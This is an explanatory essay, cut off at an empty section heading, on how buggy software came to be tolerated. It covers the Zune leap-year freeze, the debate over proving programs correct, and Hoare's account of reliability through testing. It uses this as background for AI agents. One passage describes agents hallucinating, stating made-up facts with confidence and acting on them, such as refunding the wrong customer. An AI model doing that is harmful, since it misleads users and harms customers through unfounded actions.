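# How society came to accept buggy software, and what that implies for autonomous AI agents

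## What a software defect is, and what it means to accept one

A software defect, or bug, is a mistake in a program that can make it misbehave under certain conditions. Almost all software is released with some defects. Engineers expect them, buyers mostly put up with them, and courts often leave the resulting losses with the people who suffer them. This tolerance developed around ordinary programs and depended on certain properties of those programs. Companies now also sell AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own and sometimes state or do things with no basis. Whether people can tolerate agents' mistakes in the same way depends on which of those properties agents share.

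### Faults, failures and specifications

Engineers distinguish a mistake in software from its consequences. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) calls the mistake a fault, the wrong value or condition it produces inside the running system an error, and the misbehaviour that a user sees a failure. "Bug" and "defect" are other words for a fault. A fault can lie dormant until a particular input triggers it, and many errors never reach the user, for instance because the program overwrites the wrong value before using it.

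A small program shows the difference. On 31 December 2008 some models of the Zune, Microsoft's portable music player, stopped working for a day. CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, traces the blackout to a few lines that turn a count of days into a date. The player stored the date as a number of days, with 1 January 1980 as day 1. To find the current year, the program took away one year's worth of days at a time. In paraphrase, with d for the days still left and y for the year:

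```
start with y = 1980
as long as d is more than 365:
    if y is a leap year:
        if d is more than 366:
            take 366 from d and add 1 to y
    otherwise:
        take 365 from d and add 1 to y
```

For an ordinary date such as 10 January 1981, which is day 376, the loop begins in 1980, a leap year. Since 376 is more than 366, the program subtracts 366, moves on to 1981 and stops with 10 days left, correctly giving the tenth day of 1981.

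On 31 December 2008 the count stood at 10,593. The loop correctly subtracted the days of the previous 28 years, leaving 366, because that day was the 366th of 2008. The loop could end only if the remaining count was 365 or less, and in a leap year the program subtracted days only if the count was more than 366. At exactly 366 it could do neither, so the loop repeated forever. (CITP's post gives the starting count as 10,592, one too few under its own numbering. From 10,592 the loop would have ended normally.) According to *Hello w0rld0*, a post on Microsoft's developer site, the date check was part of the start-up sequence, so restarting the player only ran the loop again. The next day the count was one higher, so the program could subtract the year's days and the players worked.

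The fault was present every day, but it caused a failure, a frozen player, on only one day in each four-year cycle. A tester who tried the player on any other day would have seen nothing wrong.

To call the frozen player a failure, we need some idea of what the program should have done. Engineers call a statement of what a program should do a specification. The Zune loop should take the count and return the correct year and the day within that year. Most programs have no specification so clear. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system can comply with its written specification and still fail its users, because the specification left out something they needed. Some failures are therefore, in their words, "subjective and disputable". *What Is a 'Bug'?*, an article in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, describes food delivery robots in Pittsburgh that waited on kerb ramps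 for the crossing signal to change. Wheelchair users who needed the ramps had to stay in the traffic lane. The article counts this behaviour as a bug, even though the robots may have moved exactly as their designers intended.

A residual defect is a fault that remains in software after release. Undiscovered faults can't be counted, so estimates of their number are rough. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) guessed that one bug per thousand lines of code remains after design reviews, quality assurance and trial use. Gray worked with data from Tandem Computers, which made computers that keep running when parts fail. Tandem supplied its customers with about 4 million lines of code, which would contain about 4,000 residual defects at that rate.

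### Three kinds of acceptance

Society accepts buggy software in three senses. Engineers release software they know has faults, buyers keep using it, and the law leaves the losses with the people hurt by its failures.

Experienced engineers assume, according to CITP, that any large program contains errors, and they distrust anyone who claims otherwise. They also accept specific faults that they have already found. Development teams receive more bug reports than they have time for, so they sort them and mark some WONTFIX. Some teams work with an error budget, an agreed allowance of failures that lets them release new features faster. Medical devices can also be released with known faults. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance for manufacturers, *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions*, has a heading for "Unresolved Software Anomalies". An earlier draft,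 quoted in RAPS's *FDA issues draft guidance for device software*, allowed a manufacturer to leave anomalies in a release if a risk assessment supported deferring them.

Microsoft has deliberately kept a known fault in its spreadsheet program Excel, which treats 1900 as a leap year although it was not one. Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year* explains that an older spreadsheet, Lotus 1-2-3, made the same assumption because it made leap years easier to handle, and that Excel copied it so that users could move worksheets between the two programs. Correcting the fault now would shift almost every date in existing worksheets by one day. Leaving it alone only means that the function that gives the day of the week is wrong for dates before 1 March 1900, which few people use. The fault was still there in 2026, and PC Gamer's *Today I learned that Excel incorrectly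 assumes 1900 was a leap year* concluded that Microsoft would never fix it.

Excel's users accept this fault too, though hardly any of them have thought about it. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as "accepted dependence" and note that the acceptance may be written into a contract, unthinking, or even unwilling, when a user has no alternative. Continued use is therefore weak evidence that buyers are content with the software's quality.

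Legal acceptance of a defect means that the person harmed usually cannot recover the loss from the developer. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) describes two protections for sellers in the United States. The first is the economic loss rule, which varies by state and generally prevents people from suing for negligence over lost money alone, without injury or property damage. The second is the disclaimer, a contract term by which the seller refuses or limits responsibility for defects. Courts routinely enforce disclaimers.

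These three kinds of acceptance often occur together, but any of them can be missing. Gray mentions a Tandem study in which a high percentage of outages came from known faults that the supplier had fixed but customers were still running. Customers had reason to hold off, since every change to a working system brings its own risk, and the same study advised them to install a software fix only if the bug was causing outages. A court can also refuse to excuse a defect that engineers and buyers have let pass. Musser cites a case in which a software flaw made a heart monitor burn a patient's heart, and the court allowed the suit to go ahead because the harm was physical. Some computer security specialists regard errors as inevitable but have long argued that developers should pay for more of the damage. The wheelchair users in Pittsburgh had not bought a robot or agreed to anything.

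### AI agents and hallucinations

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as databases, browsers or payment systems. *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, a notice from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), describes agents as systems with access to external tools that perform tasks independently in the real world. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text. A chatbot shows that text to a person, who decides what to do with it, whereas an agent has additional software that treats some of the text as commands. For example, the software runs a database search and passes the result back to the model, which produces the next command. A shop might let an agent resolve a customer's complaint by giving it access to the order records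 and the power to issue refunds.

A hallucination is a confident output of an AI model that has no basis in fact or in the material the model was working from. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares it to a student giving a plausible guess in a hard exam instead of admitting uncertainty. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any inaccurate or misleading information that a system presents as factual. The difference matters when the source is wrong. If the shop's records contain a false delivery date and the agent repeats it, the statement is a hallucination only under the broader definition, because the agent had a basis for it.

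An agent can act on a guess. For example, an agent that makes up an order number may then refund the wrong customer. In the vocabulary of faults and failures, a hallucination is a failure because it is what the user sees. Calling something a hallucination doesn't identify what in the system produced it.

### Four properties behind the word "deterministic"

People often explain the difference between ordinary software and AI by calling the former deterministic. In the strict sense a program is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever the input and the internal state are the same. Nothing in the definition of software requires this, as Musser notes, and programs that use statistical AI models are software like any other. In practice, though, the word tends to carry four separate claims:

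1. An engineer can repeat a failure by setting up the same conditions again.
2. An engineer can trace the failure to a place in the code.
3. An engineer can repair that place for good, so that the fault does not return unless someone puts it back.
4. The version that runs is the version that the testers tested.

This is a working division for the comparison with agents and does not come from the engineering literature. The Zune loop fits all four claims. Anyone can make the player freeze, as often as they like, by setting its clock to 31 December 2008. The cause is a missing case in one comparison. Adding an instruction to leave the loop when exactly 366 days remain in a leap year fixes the problem for that year and every later leap year. The program on the player stays unchanged until someone installs an update.

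In a strictly deterministic system, a failure will repeat if an engineer recreates both the input and the internal state, but the engineer may still be unable to trace its cause. For example, a statistical model with fixed settings can return the same wrong answer to the same question every time, yet that answer depends on a vast number of learned numerical values rather than on any line a programmer wrote. Engineers can also sometimes trace a failure they cannot reproduce. At the sites Gray describes, operators saved a copy of the system's state before restarting it so that engineers could analyse the failure later.

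Lasting repair is a separate issue. Avižienis and colleagues class maintenance as a form of development, with the same opportunities for new mistakes, and the Excel case shows that a repair can be technically possible and still do more harm than the fault. Whether the running version is the one that was tested depends least of all on determinism, because suppliers can now change most software remotely after the sale. If a supplier replaces a program overnight, the earlier tests apply only to the old version, even if both versions are perfectly deterministic.

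The distinction matters because different ways of living with defects depend on different properties. A buyer who waits for a patch relies on the repair lasting, while a regulator who approves a device after testing relies on it not changing afterward. Each historical section below ends with a note on which of the four properties its arrangement relied on.

Ordinary software does not always have all four, and the usual exception is the timing fault. Suppose two cash machines serve a joint account that holds £100, and both customers withdraw £20. Each machine reads the balance, subtracts 20 and writes the result back. If one finishes before the other starts, the account correctly ends at £60. If both read the balance before either writes, it ends at £80 and the bank is £20 short. Programmers call this a race condition. The outcome depends on a difference of perhaps a few thousandths of a second,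 which an engineer may be unable to recreate. Monitoring the program can also change the timing enough to make the failure disappear.

Gray called faults of this elusive kind Heisenbugs, after Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and called the repeatable kind Bohrbugs, after Bohr's model of the atom. To see how common each was, Gray went through the error logs of a print-queue manager on several dozen Tandem systems. The program ran as a pair of processes. When one detected a fault, it stopped and its partner tried the same operation again. If the partner failed too, the fault was a Bohrbug, which happened with one of the 132 software faults.

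That ratio comes from a single program, and years of testing and use had already removed most of its repeatable faults. Gray also cites a study of an IBM mainframe operating system, which found that recovery routines kept the system running in 76 per cent of the cases they handled. The share of repeatable faults could be larger in that system, although a recovery routine can fail for other reasons. Both results agree with the judgement of Avižienis and colleagues that most faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive, because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

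A timing fault can still be traced to a specific place in the code. In the cash machine example, a programmer forgot to make one machine wait while the other was using the balance. Once someone finds the omission, a few added lines fix it permanently. The program that failed was the same one the testers had passed, so variation from one run to the next, which researchers have also measured in AI agents, is not by itself new to software engineering.

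## The dispute over proving programs correct, 1967 to 1991

Testers can miss a fault like the one in the cash machines because they cannot try every possible order of events. In the 1960s some computer scientists concluded that programmers should prove their programs correct, as mathematicians prove theorems, instead of relying on tests. Others thought such proofs would be impossible to produce or useless in practice. The two sides argued for more than twenty years, while most programmers went on testing.

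### The software crisis

In October 1968 more than fifty specialists from eleven countries met at Garmisch in West Germany for a conference on software sponsored by NATO's science committee. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969), the conference report, records their debate about what some of them called the "software crisis". Large systems arrived late, cost more than planned and did less than their sellers had promised.

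Some participants questioned whether there was a crisis. Buxton thought it obvious that 99 per cent of computers worked tolerably well, and Kolence disliked the word "crisis" because routine programs such as payrolls gave little trouble. Ross answered that healthy arms and legs are no help to someone having a heart attack, and Randell asked whether any system was good enough for people's lives to depend on it from second to second. The historian Hellige (2006) considers the description of the crisis greatly exaggerated and points out that it came with proposals for solving it. Much of the alarm concerned large new systems and systems that could kill people, while several of the specialists were already content with everyday programs despite their faults.

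At a second conference, in Rome in 1969, Hopkins said that each release of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's large computers, had about 1,000 errors. Hopkins also passed on a theory that IBM added features whenever the number fell below 1,000, since users seemed willing to put up with about that many.

The participants disagreed about how much testing could achieve. The computer scientist Tony Hoare argued that nobody could test a program exhaustively. Alan Perlis thought a few well-chosen cases would be enough. Edsger Dijkstra replied, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." Arithmetic supports Dijkstra. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years.

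Lucas gave a practical example from his IBM laboratory in Vienna, where researchers had tried to prove that part of a compiler was correct. (A compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can run.) The attempt exposed an error in how the compiler set aside memory. Both the compiler's writers and IBM's product tests had missed it. Lucas was convinced that the proof had cost less than the discussions among highly paid staff about whether the mechanism worked.

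### How to prove a program correct

The computer scientist John McCarthy proposed in the early 1960s that programmers write proofs and have a computer check them. In *Debug Proofs Instead of Programs* (1985), he called it "a mathematical disgrace" that programmers still debugged programs, and compared testing a program to checking a theorem by trying out numbers.

In 1967 Robert Floyd published a general method for proving programs correct. The programmer attaches statements to points in the program and proves that each statement is true whenever the program reaches that point. In 1969 Hoare turned this into a system of logical rules for different kinds of instruction. A proof in Hoare's system shows that if one condition (the precondition) holds before the program starts, another (the postcondition) will hold when it ends. The two conditions together form the specification. A proof about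 a loop also needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop begins and after every pass.

One of Hoare's examples was a program that divides by repeated subtraction, much as the Zune took away one year's days at a time. To divide a by b, the program counts the subtractions in q and keeps what is left in r:

```
start with q = 0 and r = a
as long as r is at least b:
    take b from r and add 1 to q
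```

The precondition is that a and b are whole numbers, with a at least 0 and b at least 1. The postcondition is that a = q × b + r, with r at least 0 and less than b. In other words, q is the quotient and r the remainder. The invariant is that a = q × b + r and r is at least 0. The proof has four steps:

1. Before the first pass, q is 0 and r equals a, so q × b + r equals a. The precondition ensures that r is at least 0.
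2. Suppose the invariant holds and the program makes another pass. It does so only if r is at least b, so r − b is at least 0. The new total is (q + 1) × b + (r − b), which is the same as q × b + r and therefore still equals a.
3. The loop stops only when r is less than b. Combined with the invariant, that gives the postcondition.
4. Each pass reduces r by at least 1, and r never falls below 0, so the loop must stop.

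For example, if a is 17 and b is 5, r falls from 17 to 12, then 7, then 2, while q rises from 0 to 3. A test would confirm only that case, whereas the proof covers every a and b that the precondition allows.

Hoare's original rules covered only the first three steps. They showed that the answer was right if the program ended, and the programmer had to prove separately that it would end. The Zune's date loop would have passed the first three steps, because the year and the remaining days describe the right date after every pass. It fails the fourth because, on the last day of a leap year, a pass leaves the count of days unchanged.

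### What the binary search proof left out

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. In the 1980s the computer scientist Jon Bentley used it in his book *Programming Pearls* to teach proof by invariants. The invariant is that if the item is in the list, it lies between two positions, low and high.

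Bentley's argument was sound for whole numbers in mathematics, which have no maximum. Many programs, however, store a whole number in 32 binary digits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. Bentley's program found the middle by adding low and high and halving the sum. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.3 billion, the sum is too large and typically wraps round to about −1.8 billion. The program then looks for an entry at a negative position and fails.

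Joshua Bloch, who wrote the binary search in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that his code had contained this fault for about nine years before it broke someone's program. The fault matters only in lists of more than about a billion entries, which were rare when Bentley wrote. The fix is to halve the difference between high and low and add the result to low, which never produces a number larger than high.

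W. D. Maurer of George Washington University, a supporter of proof, conceded in 1979 that a proof could ignore the size of the numbers a machine can hold. In a letter in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (Communications of the ACM), he regarded such a proof as incomplete until someone also proved the translated program correct on the actual machine. Henry Spencer (1986), in *Mathematical checking of programs*, a message to an online forum on computer risks, remarked on how many errors people had found in small programs published as examples of proven correctness. He would not have flown on an airliner whose programmers claimed complete confidence in their proofs, but he still thought proof valuable for finding errors.

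### Proofs that nobody reads

Perlis, who had defended testing in Rome, helped to write the best-known attack on program proofs, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979). It began with how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. A written proof does not settle whether the theorem is true. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. Mathematicians gain confidence in a theorem by explaining it to colleagues, sending it to referees, restating it in their own terms and using it in other work. When there is a mistake, other mathematicians correct it.

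DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis thought program proofs could not go through this process. The proof of even a small program can run to dozens of pages of shallow algebra, and nobody would read it for pleasure or borrow from it for another program. In a version of the paper presented in 1977, they described a text editor at Berkeley with a fast search routine that its author had proved correct. Another programmer, who did not understand the routine, replaced it with a slower one.

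They argued that having a computer check the proofs would not help either. They thought fully automatic checking was out of the question. Even if it were possible, a programmer who submitted 300 lines and got back 20,000 lines of proof and the word "VERIFIED" would not know how the program behaved outside its limits. The programmer might also leave out safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected none.

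De Millo and colleagues also objected that proof depends on a specification. Someone has to turn what people want from a program into a formal statement, and no formal proof can cover that step. Real specifications are long and peculiar. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, needed more than 3,000 pay rates. Specifications also change daily or even hourly, and changing a single line of the program might invalidate its proof. De Millo and colleagues concluded that programmers should aim for reliability rather than perfection, as the builders of bridges and aircraft do, which meant accepting on principle that some defects would remain.

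### The replies

Dijkstra had already answered the 1977 version in *A political pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. He accused it of drawing a caricature, in which each line of program needed 66 lines of proof, and then declaring the caricature unfit for discussion. Researchers were in fact exchanging and criticising shorter, more elegant proofs. He also complained that it confused a love of perfection with a claim to have achieved it.

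Many of the letters that Communications of the ACM printed in November 1979 were from delighted readers. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, would rather have "a program with two bugs now than a perfect program next year". He thought mistakes in specifications did more damage than ordinary bugs, and that neither tests nor proofs could detect them, because the program does exactly what the specification requires.

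Leslie Lamport, of the research institute SRI International, replied that a general election cannot decide whether a theorem is true. He thought that a program without an argument for its correctness was like a conjecture, and that programmers who publish their work should have to convince readers as mathematicians do.

Maurer went through the paper point by point. Maurer noted that programmers trust compilers even though nobody reads the machine instructions that compilers produce, and that they could come to trust a proof checker in the same way. Not every change to a program would ruin its proof, either. If each part has its own precondition and postcondition, a programmer who changes one part can keep the proofs of the others. But proofs were still expensive. Maurer offered to prove a two-page cheque-writing program correct for about $10,000 and admitted that this was not good value.

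Maurer also disputed the claim that nobody gets excited about a program proof. A colleague had been unable to show that a short program for sorting 100 numbers would always finish, because its position in the list kept moving back and forth. Maurer was a mile down the motorway when he thought of the answer, and he drove back to explain it. He took the number of pairs in the wrong order, doubled it, subtracted the current position and added 99. The result falls on every pass and never drops below zero, so the program must end. De Millo and colleagues replied that this proved their point, because a compact puzzle attracts readers but nobody would be as excited about a proof of the report-writing code in an accounting package. They also said there was no objective evidence that proof worked as well as even unsystematic testing.

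McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, wrote that supporters had expected from the beginning that the proofs would be too long and dull for people to check, so they wanted computers to check them. McCarthy also listed what could still go wrong after a program was proved correct. The machine might break down, its manual might describe it wrongly, the compiler or the proof checker might contain a fault, or the specification might not match what the customer wanted. In one example, a program directs aircraft as they land. Mathematics can address whether the program gives the right instructions for the signals it receives, but a safe landing also depends on sensors, radio links and pilots who obey.

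McCarthy's answer meets the objection about readers, since a computer can check 20,000 lines however dull they are, and computers did later check proofs of substantial programs. It does not meet the objection about specifications. A person still has to judge whether the specification matches what people need, as Maurer and McCarthy both accepted. Lipton, who co-wrote the paper, admitted to mixed feelings about it in *A Polemical Overreach?* (2019) but still asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" According to Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, the paper also caused funding for program verification to fall and led people to advise students to avoid the field.

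### Software that nobody could test

De Millo and colleagues trusted engineers to make software reliable by using and improving it. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas described a system that engineers would have no chance to improve through use. The Strategic Defense Initiative, which President Reagan had announced in 1983, was meant to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. Parnas resigned from a panel advising on its computing and published his reasons.

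Parnas pointed out that military software usually becomes dependable only after people have used it in the field and programmers have corrected it there. The first realistic trial of the missile defence would be a nuclear war, which would be over before anyone could correct the program. Proof could not replace such a trial, because the designers could not know what weapons and decoys an enemy would send and so could not write an adequate specification to prove the program against. The panel that Parnas had left replied that the system could consist of loosely connected parts that engineers could test separately. That would reduce the problem, but engineers could not learn how an enemy would behave by testing the parts.

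### Fetzer and the physical machine

In *Program Verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection to proving programs correct. He distinguished an algorithm, an abstract procedure, from a program running on a computer, a physical process. Mathematicians can prove facts about an algorithm, but only observation can show how a physical process behaves, and observation never gives mathematical certainty. The division proof, for instance, shows that r ends up smaller than b, but not that the memory chip holding r works. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable proof of a running program's performance was impossible even in theory.

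In March 1989, ten researchers protested in "Editorial Process Verification," a letter in *Communications of the ACM*. They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that he had cited no one who promised absolute certainty about a physical machine. Fetzer called them "The Gang of Ten" and compared their behaviour to that of religious zealots. The editor, Peter Denning, defended publishing the article, saying that four computer scientists had reviewed it and that Fetzer had revised it four times.

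Hoare had made claims close to the view Fetzer attacked. The logician Jon Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) quoted his claim that programming is an exact science, because every consequence of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Spencer's 1986 message also quoted Hoare as saying that proof was technically "a completely reliable method of ensuring the correctness of programs", though Hoare added that it needed suitable attitudes and management to be effective.

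Other critics replied that Fetzer's argument would rule out much more than program proofs. Bevier, Smith and Young, whom Barwise quotes, noted that a physical logic gate does not always behave like its mathematical counterpart, but the difference is small enough to ignore. If it were not, nobody could use mathematics in physics either. Barwise thought that Fetzer was clear about the difference between a mathematical model and the thing it represents, but that researchers in program verification sometimes confused the two. A proof concerns the model, and people need separate evidence, usually from experience, that the machine matches it. For computers, that evidence is often good. Fetzer was therefore right that a proof cannot guarantee how a machine will behave, but a proof can still be useful, just as engineers have good reason to calculate whether a bridge will stand even though the calculation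 cannot guarantee it.

### The VIPER affair

Within two years the meaning of "proof" became a legal question. Researchers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, had designed a microprocessor called VIPER for systems whose failure could kill people. Its promoters advertised it as the first commercially available microprocessor with both a formal specification and a proof that the chip conformed to it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie tells the story in *Mechanizing Proof* (2001), a history of the dispute.

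The designers described VIPER at several levels. The top level specified what each instruction should do, and the lower levels added detail down to the individual logic gates. A complete proof would have to show that each level correctly implemented the one above. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University worked on the upper levels, using a computer to check the reasoning. The designers relied largely on simulation and other checks for the gates. Cohn warned publicly against reading too much into the word "proof". In the Fetzer quarrel, the ten protesters recommended one of Cohn's technical reports, and Fetzer praised a forthcoming paper by Cohn for its grasp of the issues, although Cohn rejected Fetzer's analysis.

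Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt reviewed VIPER for NASA and found no complete formal proof connecting its top-level specification to its gates. Both worked for Computational Logic, a company that specialised in verification, and neither was hostile to it. One of their colleagues, Donald Good, had signed the letter against Fetzer. They objected that simulation and informal argument, however careful, are not mathematical proof.

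Charter Technologies, which had invested in selling the chip, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991, alleging that the Ministry had misrepresented what the designers had proved. The Ministry contested the claim. A judge might have had to decide whether "proof" in a sales claim means a complete chain of formal deductions or any argument that competent engineers find convincing, but Charter went into liquidation later that year, before the case reached a hearing.

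### What programmers did in the end

The dispute produced no agreed definition of proof. In practice, a few specialists went on proving small or critical programs, while most programmers tested, released and repaired theirs. Brian Hayes, reviewing MacKenzie's book for American Scientist in 2002, wrote that engineers still seldom attempted proofs of large programs. He thought practical difficulties usually stopped them long before Fetzer's philosophical objection could matter. For example, if two variable names refer to the same place in memory, an instruction that changes one also changes the other, and the programmer may not notice. In 1996 Hoare asked how software had become so reliable without proof.

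Both sides assumed that an engineer could trace a failure to a place in the code and fix that place permanently. Hoare's rules apply to a program one instruction at a time, and a failed proof points to the instructions that need attention. De Millo and colleagues relied on the same assumption, because a program improves with use only if engineers can find its faults and their repairs last. Repeating a failure mattered more to testers than to provers, since a proof covers all permitted runs at once.

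The two sides disagreed about whether the version of a program that runs would be the version someone had checked. De Millo and colleagues thought that programs changed too often for a proof to keep up, whereas Maurer thought that programmers could update a proof along with the program. Fetzer raised a harder case in replying to the ten protesters. If cruise missiles could rewrite their own programs on the way to the target, Fetzer suggested, anyone who wanted to prove those programs correct would have to go along on the flight.

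## How testing and repair made remaining bugs tolerable, 1968 to 2002

Hoare had expected unreliable programs to limit how large software could grow. By the mid-1990s, however, telephone exchanges ran on tens of millions of lines of code that programmers updated thousands of times a year, and almost nobody had proved any of it correct. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, Hoare (1996) concluded that programmers had made software reliable through ordinary engineering. They reviewed designs, tested hard, repaired products already in use and built in more protection than they expected to need. He also gave some credit to theory, which had led to programming languages that catch certain mistakes automatically. Hoare relied heavily on what programmers and managers in industry told him, so the paper is stronger on how large companies worked than on measured results.

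### Reviews and tests

In a review, a designer explains to colleagues why a design should work, and the project goes no further until they are satisfied. IBM had a formal version by the 1970s. Fagan (1976), in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development*, gave each participant a defined role and used the records of past inspections to reduce errors in later work. Hoare thought effort was most useful at the start, when a team decides what the program should do, because most cancelled projects had begun to fail then.

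Those cancellations complicate Hoare's question, because software that never enters service cannot fail in service. The programs in use are therefore a favourable sample of the programs people try to write. Software projects still ran into trouble after 1996. According to the National Academies' *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), 11 of 16 major projects to modernise US air traffic control were over budget in 2005, and software was the main reason for the projects' troubles.

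Dijkstra's remark that testing shows only the presence of bugs seemed to leave tests with little value as evidence. Hoare answered that tests can check the method of production, as they do in factories. When a product fails a factory test, good engineers discard it, then look for the cause in the production line and correct it there. Similarly, if a team writes severe tests before it writes the program, and the program passes them all first time, the team has reason to trust its own methods. That trust extends to untested parts of the program, as long as the same people wrote them with the same care.

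Hoare (2009) wrote in *Retrospective* that tests "test the programmer, not the program". He thought rigorous testing soon persuaded error-prone programmers, himself included, to leave the profession. He also thought his basic mistake had been to set proof in opposition to testing.

Many teams took the less demanding approach of correcting errors as they found them. To keep one correction from undoing another, they used regression tests, which programmers rerun after every change to check that what worked before still works. In the large systems Hoare described, programmers sent in their changes daily or weekly, and a central site combined them and ran the tests overnight. If a test failed, everyone kept using the previous version. The tests included every one that had ever exposed a bug, because bugs often arise in obscure code, and the next person to change that code is likely to make the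 same mistake.

### Why repair pays at first and then stops

Correcting bugs one at a time works well at first, even in a program with thousands of them. Hoare attributed this to the very repetitive ways people use even general-purpose programs. Engineers call the mix of inputs and conditions that a system encounters in actual use its operational profile. Faults on commonly used paths through the code cause failures almost at once, and programmers remove them, leaving faults on paths that hardly anyone uses. When a supplier delivered a new version, customers reported nearly all the errors in their first runs, and after that the reports fell to a low, almost constant rate.

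Hoare then estimated how many faults remain at that point. Suppose customers report 100 new errors a year, and analysis shows that each would normally occur only once in 5,000 years. If there are N such faults, they produce N/5,000 errors a year:

N / 5,000 = 100, so N = 500,000

Correcting every error as it appears removes 100 faults a year. At that rate, removing 100,000 faults, a fifth of the total, would take 1,000 years, or slightly longer because reports would become rarer as faults were removed. Hoare concluded that beyond a certain stage both the customer and the supplier gain by leaving such errors unreported and uncorrected.

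He gave no source for the 5,000 years, but the same figure appears in a study that Edward Adams of IBM published in 1984. Adams examined failure reports for nine of IBM's most widely used software products and estimated how often each fault would trouble a user. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality Control*, reproduced the results. These are the averages for the nine products:

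| Years of use between failures caused by one fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column follows from the other two. A fault in the bottom row causes a failure about 3,000 times as often as one in the top row, so a few such faults cause more failures than a great many that rarely show up. The two groups of faults that caused failures most often made up 1.4 per cent of the faults and 53.7 per cent of the failures, while the two that did so least often made up 61.6 per cent of the faults and 2.9 per cent of the failures. The pattern was nearly the same in all nine products, and the group that caused failures least often always made up between 31 and 35 per cent of the faults.

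Adams concluded that most of the benefit of repair came from removing a small number of frequent faults early in a product's life. After a program had accumulated hundreds of months of total use, a typical customer did better installing a fix only after hitting the problem than installing every fix in advance.

The 5,000-year figure comes from adding up many customers' usage. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, explained that IBM could do this because it charged by machine usage. Jones considers the data set tiny but one of the few public ones that record how much people used the software.

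Hoare's figure of half a million faults assumes that each one causes an error once in 5,000 years across all customers together, but Adams's 5,000 years are years of one customer's use. With 1,000 customers, such a fault would appear somewhere every five years, so 500 faults would be enough to produce 100 reports a year. A supplier could remove a good part of them within a few years. Half a million is also high by Hoare's other estimate of one to ten errors per thousand lines of delivered code, since a program would need at least 50 million lines to contain that many. The argument about diminishing returns still holds, but the thousand years should not be taken as a measurement.

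Other data also show diminishing returns from testing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the testing of a command and control system, during which programmers tried to correct the fault behind each failure. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

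Repair is also risky. According to Cobb and Mills, Adams found that most failures came from faults that programmers had introduced while trying to fix others. Removing a fault that appears once in 5,000 years is not worth even a small risk of adding one that appears every month.

Cobb and Mills rejected the idea that people must learn to live with software failures. They promoted Cleanroom engineering, in which programmers argue that each part of a program is correct before anyone runs it, and separate testers then try the whole program on a random sample of expected uses. Using Adams's data, they calculated that testing with such a sample improved reliability 21 times as effectively as tests designed to cover every path through the program. One of their examples was the software in an IBM typewriter, which had millions of users and no reported failure in six years. They chose their examples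 from projects that had used their own techniques, and a typewriter has a narrower range of uses than an operating system. Still, the example shows that some of the failures buyers accepted as inevitable could have been avoided.

### Spare code, data audits and restarts

Civil engineers build a beam several times stronger than the load requires. As memory and processing became cheap, programmers could add similar safety margins. They reserved more space than any record should need and wrote checks for situations that another part of the program was supposed to have ruled out. Programs ignored messages that looked implausible and stopped waiting for replies that took too long. Hoare reported that less than 20 per cent of the code in a large system ever ran in normal testing and operation, and he attributed this partly to such precautions.

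Extra code strengthens a program less reliably than extra steel strengthens a structure, because every added line can contain a fault. Programmers also avoided disturbing old code by copying it and changing the copy. If the original had a bug, the copy had it too, and someone had to find and fix it again.

Some protections worked while the system was running. One was the data audit, a program that regularly checks the system's records and resets any suspicious entry to a safe value. In a telephone exchange, an audit might find a line marked busy with no call on it and mark it free. Hoare reported that audits had lengthened the average time between crashes of one kind of system from hours to months. The audits occasionally caused a call to be lost, but callers hardly noticed. Hoare pointed out that treating records this way would be unacceptable in air traffic control.

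If the audits failed, the system could restart from a recently saved valid state, sometimes so quickly that the restart was noticeable only in the log. No one had to know whether a software fault or a temporary hardware fault had caused the problem. Restarts suit the elusive faults that Gray had found in Tandem's computers.

### Counting the deaths

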